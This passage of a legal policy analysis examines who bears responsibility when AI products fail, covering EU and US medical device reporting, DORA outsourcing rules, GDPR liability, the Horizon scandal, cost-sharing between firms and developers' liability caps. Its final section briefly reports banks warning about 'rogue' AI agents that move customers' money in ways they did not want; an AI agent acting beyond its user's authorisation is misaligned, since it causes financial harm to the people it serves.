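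The threshold for modifications is lower than the AI Act's, because a change counts if it *may* affect compliance, and the article does not exempt changes that the first manufacturer planned. It does exempt adaptations for an individual patient, so a nurse who adjusts the alert threshold for one patient would not make the hospital a manufacturer. However, a hospital that rewrote the product's instructions to the model for every ward might become one.

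If a model developer replaces the model behind an API, a regulator would more likely hold the integrator to its duty to control its suppliers than treat the developer as a manufacturer under Article 16. Read literally, Article 16 could apply to the developer, because the replacement changes every medical product that relies on the API, possibly in ways that affect the products' compliance. But it would be odd to make a developer the manufacturer of devices it has never heard of.

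Article 22 covers firms that combine several products and market them as a system. If one of the devices lacks the CE marking, which declares that a product meets EU rules, the firm takes on a manufacturer's duties for the whole system. This rule would not resolve Schnurr's case of the four linked hospital systems, because the hospital markets nothing.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

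Under FDA guidance, such a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For the ward product, the plan could let the integrator adopt a newer version of the general-purpose model after testing it with the clinical adaptation on 5,000 stored sets of notes. The new version might have to detect at least 92% of deteriorating patients and raise at most 10% more false alarms than the old one. If it failed, the integrator would have to keep the old version or apply to the FDA.

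This procedure could have prevented the failure in the hospital example, but only if the integrator decided when the new model went live. If the developer replaces a hosted model overnight, the integrator has no time to test it, so an integrator with such a plan needs a contract that keeps the old version available until it finishes testing the new one. The plan does not bind the developer, but it gives the integrator a good reason to insist on that term.

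### How American hospitals and manufacturers share the reporting

American manufacturers and importers have had to report device failures since December 1984. Congress extended the duty to hospitals through the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, according to the FDA. Title 21, Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) contains the rules and also requires hospitals to keep files on adverse events.

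A hospital has ten work days to report after it learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Under the rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who made the device. Hospitals must also send the FDA an annual report.

A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA after learning of it from any source, under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline drops to five work days if the problem needs urgent action or the FDA asks for faster reports, according to rapath's summary of the rules, *21 CFR Part 803*.

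US device law is stricter with hospitals than EU law is, but it gives manufacturers more time to report failures. But hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. If a device misses an alert and a nurse notices the patient deteriorating anyway, the manufacturer will probably hear of the failure only if the hospital chooses to report it.

### How useful are the reports?

The FDA publishes reports on device failures, so researchers can examine them. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI or machine learning. AI had possibly contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25.2%), and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The share with a possible AI contribution could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

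The study measures what reports contain, not how often AI devices fail, and it can't count unreported failures. It still shows that a legally required report may not contain enough information to find the cause of a failure. Hospital staff may not know that a product contains a language model, let alone which version was running. It would probably help if the form required the manufacturer to give the model version and the date of the last update.

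Hospitals also often lack a published error rate for an AI device, and without one they cannot easily tell a new fault from the misses they should have expected. Radiology Business' *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety* describes a study of 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023, of which 531 were for radiology. The researchers compared the FDA's decision summaries with its databases on approvals, adverse events and recalls. Key safety information had been shared before approval for fewer than 30% of the devices.

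Lee (2025) found that public companies had made more than 90% of the recalled units of AI devices, and suggested that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be one reason. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all units these companies made. The study also left out software updates that firms had not labelled as recalls, which is a serious gap for AI products because a firm may be able to fix a fault remotely without calling the fix a recall.

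### Chatbots whose developers disclaim medical use

These duties apply only to medical devices, and software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains. In 2012 the CJEU held that a system that records brain activity is not a medical device unless its manufacturer intends it for medical use.

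Suppose a doctor pastes the notes of ten patients into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whom to see first. The chatbot puts the sickest patient last, and treatment comes too late. If the developer forbids medical use in its terms and has never advertised to doctors, the chatbot is probably not a medical device. In that case, device law doesn't require anyone to report the failure, investigate it or warn other hospitals. The American reporting duty for hospitals doesn't apply either, because it covers only devices. The same mistake by the ward-alert product would trigger all of these duties, even if both products used the same model.

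A disclaimer does not always keep a chatbot from being regulated as a medical device. EU law also considers a product's instructions and promotional material, so a developer that tells hospitals how well its chatbot diagnoses disease has probably given it a medical purpose. The case is harder if the developer makes no such claims but knows from its usage data that thousands of doctors ask clinical questions, because knowing about a use is not the same as intending it. A developer may also prefer not to check how doctors use its chatbot.

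The AI Act fills little of this gap. Apart from certain uses, such as emergency triage, medical AI is high-risk under the Act only if device law covers it. The hospital doesn't clearly become the manufacturer under device law either, because Article 16 covers changes to the purpose of something that is already a device. The patient may still have a claim under product liability law, which considers foreseeable use, but regulators might never learn of the failure.

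Extending the hospital's reporting duty would be the simplest remedy. A hospital can find out which tools its staff use, and it could report any software that may have contributed to serious harm, whatever uses the developer's terms allow. Some staff might hide their use of a forbidden chatbot, so the duty would work better in hospitals that permit such tools and keep a record of them.

### Device rules and the AI Act

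AI devices are due to come under the AI Act as well as device law in August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that the AI Act amendments exempted machinery but not medical devices. The European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, while the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep both regimes. The Council prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association.

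The Commission's proposal to revise the device rules would make device law the main framework for AI devices, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. The Commission would then update the safety requirements in Annex I of the device rules to take account of the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*. Manufacturers would follow one set of requirements instead of two overlapping ones.

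Health Action International opposed a similar change in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), when Parliament was considering the AI Act amendments. The group argued that AI devices would still be called high-risk but would lose the duties that give the label meaning, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap.

The objection is stronger for some duties than for others. The Commission could copy a design requirement, such as logging, into Annex I fairly easily. But Annex I concerns the device itself, so it is a poor place for duties on hospitals and suppliers. The AI Act's rules on incident reports by hospitals and written agreements with suppliers address weaknesses in device law, and a revision that removed them without replacing them would leave patients worse off.

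Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks. According to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, the member states adopted their joint position on 8 December and still have to agree on a final text with Parliament.

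### The hospital example on a timeline

Suppose the injury happens in 2029, with both sets of EU rules in force, and the hospital tells the integrator about it on the last day American law would allow.

| Event | Reports in the EU | Reports in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March: the hospital suspects that the missed alert contributed to the injury | Hospital to integrator immediately, then to the authorities, under the AI Act; device law only encourages a report | Hospital to integrator by 19 March |
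| 19 March: the integrator learns of the injury | Integrator to national authority by 29 March if the deterioration was unanticipated, otherwise by 3 April | Integrator to FDA by 18 April |
| 9 April: the integrator finds that alerts fell at every hospital after the model update | Integrator to national authority by 11 April if this is a serious public health threat | Integrator to FDA by 16 April if the problem needs urgent action |
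| 10 April: the integrator lowers the alert threshold everywhere | Integrator to national authority before the change, unless it is urgent; notice to all hospitals without delay | Integrator to FDA by 24 April, under a separate rule on corrections |
| The investigation ends | Integrator's final report to national authority, with no fixed date | Integrator to FDA within 30 days of receiving new information |

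The integrator's first EU deadline is debatable, because any maker of a ward alarm should anticipate that the alarm will miss some patients, but perhaps not that another firm's update will make it miss more. Reporting by 29 March would be safer.

The integrator can protect patients on 10 April without knowing exactly what went wrong. A lower threshold should restore many of the missing alerts whether the model, the adaptation or the original setting caused the problem, although it may cause more false alarms. Finding the fault is harder because the developer and the fine-tuner have no duty to report at any point in the timeline. The safety notice goes to hospitals that use this product. A rival product built on the same model might have the same fault, and its maker would have to learn of it from the public database or from its own patients.

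### What carries over to AI outside medicine

Several of these duties could apply outside medicine. The vendor of a recruitment or lending tool could be required to report when in doubt, and its resellers could be required to forward complaints. A duty to hold financial cover would be useful wherever the firm that owes compensation is likely to be small. Reports should also go to the model developer, although device law does not require this, because a fault in one model can affect products in several industries at once.

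Individual incident reports would work less well outside medicine. A hospital has trained staff and detailed records, and a patient's injury is often visible. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell that the software misread their CV, and the employer never finds out how well they would have done the job. Monitoring trends is more promising in hiring. A vendor could compare how many applicants from different groups reached the shortlist before and after an update, and report a significant change without waiting for a complaint.

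Device law also relies on each device having a narrow intended purpose, which gives the manufacturer a specific use to test and the regulator a standard to enforce. This can work for a lending tool but not for a general-purpose model. Recalls are similarly limited, because withdrawing a model over a fault in one use would disrupt thousands of products that work properly. Keeping the previous version available would often be a better correction.

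Copying the full device regime would also be expensive. The European Commission found that its device rules had improved safety and transparency, but often at a disproportionate cost to manufacturers, about 90% of which are small or medium-sized. Much of that cost comes from gathering clinical evidence and obtaining certificates before sale. Lawmakers could require AI vendors to report and correct failures without putting every product through a similar approval process.

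## Can an institution that buys AI pass its responsibility to the supplier?

Medical device law puts most of its duties on the firm that makes the product, whereas financial regulation starts with the institution that buys it. For decades, banks have hired other companies to run their computers and process their payments. Regulators allow this on the condition that the bank stays responsible for the tasks it delegates.

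The institution owes this responsibility mainly to its regulator. If a software company's lending tool wrongly refuses loans, the bank can't defend itself to the regulator by blaming the software company. Whether a refused applicant receives compensation depends on other law, such as equality or data protection law. Applicants still benefit indirectly, because a bank that must answer for its supplier has a reason to demand records and corrections from it.

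*AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) cites a committee of India's central bank, which noted in 2025 that AI makes it less clear who is responsible for what. Under the outsourcing rule, a regulator can act against the institution without first working that out.

### What a financial firm must do under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology services, including cloud computing, software and data analytics, so it very probably covers a model that a bank uses through an API. Under Article 28, a firm that buys such services remains "fully responsible" for its obligations under DORA and financial services law (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022).

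A financial institution remains responsible even when its supplier has regulatory duties of its own. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, received a question about a technology supplier that doubted whether DORA's terms applied to it, because it was already subject to the EU's general cybersecurity law. EIOPA answered that financial firms can't delegate their DORA obligations. By the same reasoning, a bank could not rely on a developer's compliance with the AI Act instead of doing its own checks.

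Before signing a contract, the firm must vet the supplier and decide whether the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. For these functions, it must also consider how hard the supplier would be to replace. If the supplier may subcontract, the firm must assess whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the work. It must keep a register of all its ICT contracts and, for critical or important functions, a tested plan for leaving the supplier.

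Article 30 lists terms that the contracts must contain. The table shows how some of them would apply to the lending tool that misread a freelance translator's bank statements, assuming the tool supports an important function.

| Compulsory term | Contracts covered | What it could do for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the supplier may subcontract important work, and on what conditions | All | Reveal that the tool relies on another firm's model |
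| Help with ICT incidents, free or at a price fixed in advance | All | Stop the software company from naming its price in an emergency |
| Performance targets, and notice of developments that may materially affect the service | Critical or important functions | Set a limit on misclassified payments, and give warning of a new model |
| Access, inspection and audit by the bank, someone it appoints, or its regulator | Critical or important functions | Let an auditor check how the tool classified other freelancers' payments |
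| A transition period on exit | Critical or important functions | Keep the tool running while the bank moves to another |

The term on incident help may be less useful than it looks, because DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an event that compromises the security of network and information systems. A hacked server qualifies, but a model that runs as designed and misreads freelancers' income may well not. The bank would be wise to have the contract define incidents to include repeated wrong results.

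The software company also has to be able to pass these terms up the chain. For critical or important functions, more detailed EU rules from 2025 require the financial firm to check that subcontractors grant the same rights of access and audit. This goes further than the AI Act's written agreements, which may stop at the provider's direct suppliers.

### Supervising the suppliers themselves

Suppliers accounted for a third of ICT failures in the first annual report on incidents under DORA (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). Even a large bank may struggle to inspect a supplier that serves half the industry, so DORA lets the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities, designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

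The authorities used the registers that financial firms keep to choose these suppliers, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), from ESMA, the securities authority. They assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical or important functions and how easily firms could replace it.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Accenture, Bloomberg, and several telecoms and data-centre operators. It doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is training AI models. Some of the listed companies do train models, and oversight could extend to the models they sell to banks through their cloud services.

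Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. The director of DORA's joint oversight said that AI companies had expressed interest in entering the framework, which suppliers can volunteer to join.

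For each critical supplier, one of the authorities acts as lead overseer. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes, including to how the supplier rolls out updates. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it would pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

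A supplier that rejects a recommendation faces no such penalty. Instead, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. A supplier would take this threat seriously, but regulators would hesitate to carry it out if hundreds of firms depended on the same model.

The powers are also weaker outside the EU, where regulators can inspect a supplier only if it consents and the local authority does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Regulators would face the same difficulty with a developer that keeps its staff and records in California.

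DORA oversight is meant to keep the financial system running. An overseer might therefore ask whether banks could cope with a two-day outage of a developer's API, but never examine whether the model treats freelancers fairly.

### How British and American banks are supervised

British regulators apply the same rule to banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, stated in 2021 that boards and senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities. Regulators also hold a named senior manager at each bank personally responsible for its outsourcing.

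In 2018, for example, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform that SABIS, an IT company in the same group, had built and was to run. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, on top of the £32.7 million it had paid customers in redress. The following year, they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier adequately. SABIS, which they did not regulate, received no fine.

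Britain has since added powers over suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, and regulators can then give it binding directions, which are stronger than DORA's recommendations. In January 2026 the British regulators and the European authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers, as Business Quarter notes.

In the United States, the three federal banking agencies stated in joint guidance in 2023 that using a supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law, including consumer protection law. The guidance is not binding and, unlike DORA, does not list compulsory contract terms, but examiners use it when they assess banks. The agencies can also examine services that a supplier performs for a bank, under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962.

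Supervisors mostly reach AI developers through the banks. US and European regulators have been questioning banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks (Constantin, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*, 2026, citing Reuters). A developer will take notice only if the banks pass the questions on and it values their business.

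### When either firm may owe the full compensation

Data protection law goes further than outsourcing law because the GDPR gives the affected person a claim for compensation. In the lending example, the bank is the controller and the software company is normally its processor.

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. The contract between them must require the processor to follow documented instructions and allow audits. A processor needs the controller's authorisation to hire a subcontractor, and must impose the same data protection obligations on it. If the subcontractor fails to meet them, the processor remains fully liable to the controller. If the software company hires a model developer, it is therefore liable to the bank for the developer's data protection failures.

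Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the controller or the processor. The controller is liable for damage from any unlawful processing it was involved in. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. Either can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If both are responsible, each is liable for the entire damage.

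Suppose the bank instructs the developer to delete applicants' statements after 30 days, but the developer keeps them for a year. Hackers steal the statements in the eleventh month and use them to defraud an applicant of €3,000. The developer is liable because it ignored the bank's instructions. If the bank never checked that the developer was deleting the statements, it is probably liable too. The applicant can then recover the full €3,000 from the bank without identifying the developer.

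A public body can be a controller even if it leaves all the technical work to a company. In 2023 the CJEU considered a Lithuanian health agency that had asked a company to develop a Covid-19 app but never bought it. The agency could still be a controller, because it had taken part in deciding what the app was for and how it would work. The court also held that authorities can fine a controller for processing that a processor carries out on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way that the controller could not reasonably be considered to have agreed to.

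Article 82 of the GDPR covers financial loss and distress, which the revised Product Liability Directive mostly leaves out. But the person must prove both a breach and actual damage. The translator could argue that misreading her payments breached the regulation's requirement of accurate data, though she would still have to show what damage the refused loan caused her.

### What the Post Office and Fujitsu each knew

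In Britain's Horizon scandal, the state-owned Post Office relied on a supplier's software to accuse people of theft. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but the Post Office's relationship with its supplier, Fujitsu, was much like a deployer's relationship with an integrator. Fujitsu ran the system, which recorded transactions in thousands of branches, most of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the sub-postmaster. According to the trade magazine Asian Trader, more than 900 sub-postmasters faced prosecution between 1999 and 2015 after faulty software made it appear that money was missing.

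Fujitsu knew more than the Post Office about the faults in Horizon. It kept internal logs of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Post Office denied for years that remote access was possible, although some of its staff had learned that it was. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry found that employees of both organisations had known Horizon could produce errors.

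The Post Office investigated the shortfalls itself and brought most of the prosecutions. Its investigators generally looked for evidence against the sub-postmaster, not for a software fault. The Post Office had to get detailed transaction records from Fujitsu, and the contract limited how many requests it could make each year without paying extra. Fujitsu employees also testified that the system was reliable. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise, and few sub-postmasters could get that evidence.

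In 2012 the Post Office hired independent forensic accountants, who reported defects in 2013. That year a barrister also warned the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs. The Post Office ended the accountants' work in 2015 and did not give the barrister's advice to convicted sub-postmasters until 2020. Much of the technical evidence became public only because 555 sub-postmasters sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had caused them many times.

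By 31 July 2026, claimants had received about £1,666 million, according to the British government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026):

| Scheme | Main group of claimants | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Sub-postmasters who lost money but were not convicted | £1,026 million |
| Appeals from that scheme | People dissatisfied with their settlement | £17 million |
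| Group Litigation Order Scheme | Unconvicted members of the group that sued | £235 million |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions Parliament quashed in 2024 | £319 million |
| Overturned Convictions scheme (closed) | People whose convictions the courts had quashed | £68 million |

More than 13,300 people share the Post Office Horizon redress money, an average of about £125,000 each. The Post Office and the government's business department run the redress schemes (*Post Office Horizon financial redress and legal costs data*, 2024), and taxpayers provide most of the funding. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but two years later it had paid nothing towards the schemes.

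The money also came very late. Asian Trader reports that the shortfall scheme opened in 2020 and had paid £863 million when it closed to new claims in January 2026. It paid nearly £548 million of that in 2025.

Keeping the institution responsible helped with compensation, since sub-postmasters could claim without first proving how Fujitsu and the Post Office should share the blame. It did much less to get the software's errors investigated. The Post Office would have had to repay money and reopen convictions if Horizon was at fault, so it had strong reasons to believe that the software worked. DORA's audit rights might have revealed the errors sooner, but the Post Office did not act properly on much of what it already knew. A hospital or employer that stays responsible for an AI system would have a similar reason not to look for faults, though few have the Post Office's power to prosecute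 the people who complain.

### Can a small deployer bargain with a large developer?

The most common objection to keeping the deployer responsible is that the deployer may have no real power over its supplier. A local employer that buys a recruitment tool can't rewrite the vendor's contract, let alone the contract between the vendor and the model's developer. Even if the employer had the right to an audit, it wouldn't know what to look for. Making the employer responsible could punish it for something it can't control, while the developer changes nothing.

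In recital 28 of DORA, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, legislators acknowledged that banks and other financial firms often struggle to negotiate suitable terms with suppliers, and to enforce audit rights even when their contracts contain them. ESMA received a question about whether suppliers may charge financial firms "merely for signing" the terms that DORA requires, but rejected it without answering (*Contractual agreement with ICT service providers*, 2025). Financial firms also can't always realistically threaten to switch suppliers. According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*, the European Central Bank has warned that AI concentrates financial firms' activities among a few American suppliers, and advises firms to arrange fallbacks with several suppliers.

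Standard contract terms are one answer. DORA requires both sides to consider clauses drawn up by public authorities, and EIOPA has noted that the Commission is developing such clauses for cloud services, but a supplier can consider them and still refuse. DORA's compulsory terms are stronger, because every financial firm in the EU needs them and a supplier that refuses loses all of those customers. But the duty to obtain them falls on the financial firm, so a developer that cares little about banks' business can refuse the terms and let the banks find another supplier.

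Customers can also share the work of checking a supplier. DORA allows a financial firm to use a pool of auditors, and European banks and insurers have already inspected large cloud companies together. If 40 hospitals shared a €200,000 audit, each would pay €5,000. A joint audit can test the model and the vendor's procedures, but each hospital still has to check its own settings and how its staff use the product. The American guidance suggests that banks may also get better terms by negotiating as a group.

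Direct supervision helps small customers most, since an overseer can demand documents that no single customer could get. But it covers only suppliers important enough to be designated. A vendor that sells hiring software to 300 small firms might never be designated, although its mistakes could affect tens of thousands of applicants.

These measures reduce the imbalance without removing it. There is still good reason to keep the deployer responsible, because the affected person has even less power over the developer than the deployer does and did not choose the system. An employer that can't get basic information about a recruitment tool can usually keep reading applications itself. The objection is much stronger for a small hospital if all the available products rely on the same two or three developers, and in that case the supplier should have duties of its own.

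### What public bodies and employers could adopt

The basic rule would suit both a benefits agency and an employer. Neither should be able to answer a complaint by blaming its vendor, and in many cases the law already prevents this. Outside finance, though, few institutions have a regulator that regularly asks how they manage their suppliers. Data protection authorities and equality bodies could ask some of the same questions if they had the staff.

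The terms on incident help, subcontractors and notice of important changes are undemanding enough to include in almost any contract. For small employers, it would be better if these terms applied by law to every sale of high-risk AI, because a firm with twelve staff has no chance of negotiating them. The term on incident help would have to cover wrong or discriminatory results as well as breakdowns.

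Audit rights make more sense for large public buyers. A national health service or a purchasing body for local councils could audit a product once and share the results with every hospital or council that uses it. Public buyers in the EU can also start from model clauses for purchasing AI, which a Commission-supported group of procurement specialists updated in 2025. An ordinary employer would gain more from an independent auditor's report than from audit rights. DORA similarly lets the smallest financial firms agree to leave inspections to an independent third party, according to Hannes Snellman's copy of Article 30.

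Exit plans matter most where a service can't stop. An agency that pays benefits every week needs a tested alternative, whereas an employer can often postpone a hiring round. DORA's registers would be useful in the public sector too, especially if agencies published them. Before deciding whether to appeal, a person refused a benefit could then find out which companies' systems had handled the claim.

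The Horizon case suggests two duties that DORA lacks. When many people report the same kind of error, someone independent of both the institution and its supplier should investigate. The institution should also have to contact people who may have been harmed by a known fault. If a supplier tells a benefits agency that its model misread payslips between March and June, the agency should review every refusal from those months, including those nobody appealed.

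## Who bears the cost after the injured person has been paid?

A patient who wins a product liability claim can collect the whole sum from one firm. How much that firm can then recover from the others depends on national law, the firms' contracts and whether the others can still pay. The outcome also affects future patients, because a developer that never pays for the effects of its updates has less reason to test them, and a small integrator that pays every firm's share may go out of business.

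### The right of recourse

Article 14 of the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive entitles a firm that has compensated the injured person to pursue the other firms liable under the directive, "in accordance with national law", but it doesn't set each firm's share of the cost.

The right covers manufacturers, component makers, importers and the other firms the directive makes liable, but not a hospital that only used the product. If nurses also missed the warning signs, the integrator can ask the hospital for a contribution only under national law.

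The integrator's case is harder to prove than the patient's was. The patient only had to show that the ward product was defective. To recover money, the integrator must also show that the model or the adaptation was defective, using records that the developer and the fine-tuner hold. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions help people who claim compensation for damage, but they probably do not help one firm against another. In Germany, a debtor who pays more than its share takes over the creditor's claim for the excess, so an integrator there could argue that it also takes over the patient's advantages under these rules, though no court has ruled on this yet.

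### The waiver for small software makers

Under Article 12(2) of the directive, an integrator can't recover from the maker of a defective software component if the integrator waived that right by contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet total of at most €10 million. The staff and finances of partner and linked companies count too, so a ten-person laboratory that belongs to a large technology group would not qualify.

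A fine-tuner with 20 staff could well use this rule. It would keep the protection for the adapted model it sold in 2027 even if it had grown to 200 staff by 2029. The patient loses nothing, because the waiver binds only the integrator, which remains liable for the whole product. But the integrator takes on a risk it may be unable to assess.

The Covington law firm reported in August 2026 that the German and Slovak drafts omitted Article 12(2). The German government said existing contract law makes the rule unnecessary. That is largely right, because businesses can usually agree to waive claims against each other. But German courts also review standard terms between businesses and can strike out those that put one side at an unreasonable disadvantage, so a waiver in a fine-tuner's standard terms would be less secure than one that a statute expressly recognises. Both countries have since adopted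 their laws, and a small supplier would need to check the final wording before relying on a waiver.

### How national law sets the shares

Countries mainly divide the cost by each firm's share of fault, by its contribution to the damage, or equally, and most combine these methods. The table gives long-standing rules, which the new national product liability laws may adjust. England is outside the directive, but English law governs many technology contracts.

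| Country | How the court sets the shares | If one firm can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Mainly by how far each firm caused the damage | The others share the loss, including the firm that paid |
| France | By fault, or equally if no firm was at fault | The same |
| Italy | By the risk attributable to each firm, its fault and the consequences; equally in case of doubt | The same |
| England | By what is just and equitable, given each party's responsibility | The statute sets no fixed rule |

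Equal parts need the least evidence. If three firms owe €400,000, each bears about €133,300, even if one of them did almost nothing wrong.

Causal contribution is hard to measure in software, although it sounds more precise. Suppose the developer's update and the fine-tuner's older adaptation each worked well alone and failed only together. Had either been absent, the patient would have received treatment in time, so each caused the whole injury. A judge can't calculate a percentage from these facts and will probably consider which firm could more easily have prevented the failure.

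If the cost is divided by fault, the integrator may have to prove that the developer or the fine-tuner was careless, which strict liability was meant to spare the patient from doing. The integrator could argue that the developer gave no notice of the update, or that the fine-tuner didn't retest its adaptation. Those two could reply that the integrator should have noticed the fall in alerts.

### What developers' contracts say

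Firms can replace these shares by contract, and large developers' standard terms do so in their own favour. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The limit expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, and the terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. An integrator that spends about €4,200 a month on the model could recover at most about €50,000, however serious the injury.

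The Canadian developer Cohere uses a similar formula, "total fees paid or payable" in the twelve months before the claim, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also describes OpenAI's cap as based on twelve months' payments. Its *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* lists gross negligence and wilful misconduct among the exceptions for OpenAI. An integrator could try to escape the cap by proving gross negligence, but would probably need the developer's internal records to do so.

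An indemnity could fill the gap, but those developers offer mostly concern copyright and other intellectual property. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that their use of the service infringes such rights. OpenAI's indemnity for API output also covers intellectual property claims, but under the company's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, it does not apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. Neither promise would cover an integrator's payment to an injured patient.

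Customers give indemnities too. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must cover third-party claims related to its "Inputs or other data", and the liability cap does not apply to this promise. Ward notes are inputs, so if a patient sued the developer because the model misread them, the developer could argue that the integrator must pay the entire judgment. The integrator would reply that the claim is about the model, not the notes. It could also rely on an exception for claims that arise from the developer's own violations of law, though it is unclear whether supplying a defective model would count as a violation.

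Developers also use their terms to exclude certain uses or make the customer responsible for checking results. Under OpenAI's terms, its services are "not intended" for diagnosing or treating patients, yet the company also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare. In that product's terms, OpenAI tells users to verify the output and not to rely on it primarily or solely for decisions about a patient. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that clinical use was unforeseeable, although the warnings could still help it in a dispute with an integrator over each party's share of the cost. Anthropic's customers must judge whether outputs suit their purpose and whether a human should review them. That is reasonable for a drafting assistant, but if a system fails to alert a nurse, the nurse has no output to review.

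These terms seem to be typical. In March 2025, a comparison by the contract-analysis company TermScout and Stanford University's CodeX centre found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity, according to a summary by State of AI. The summary may be unreliable, because it gives Anthropic's cap as the greater of six months' fees or $100, which doesn't match Anthropic's commercial terms. The percentages also cover AI vendors in general, so they don't show how developers' caps compare with those of smaller suppliers.

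A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. If the integrator bought the adapted model from the fine-tuner and had no contract with the developer, the developer's cap would ordinarily not limit the integrator's claim against the developer. The integrator might then recover more from that developer than from one whose terms it had accepted.

The integrator may also need two sets of proceedings to recover money through these contracts. Under Anthropic's terms, disputes with European customers go to a single arbitrator in Dublin, while the integrator might have to sue the fine-tuner in court. If the arbitrator blamed the fine-tuner and the court blamed the developer, the integrator could recover little from either.

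### When an AI agent loses a customer's money

Personal AI agents can leave a bank's customer with a loss that neither the bank nor the developer accepts. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) names Meta's Muse as an example. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that JPMorgan also warned that losses would fall on clients who gave an agent their login details. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports only that customers "could face liability" if such an agent did something they didn't want. The warning did not concern JPMorgan's own agents.

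By late November, Citi and Bank of America were giving customers similar warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

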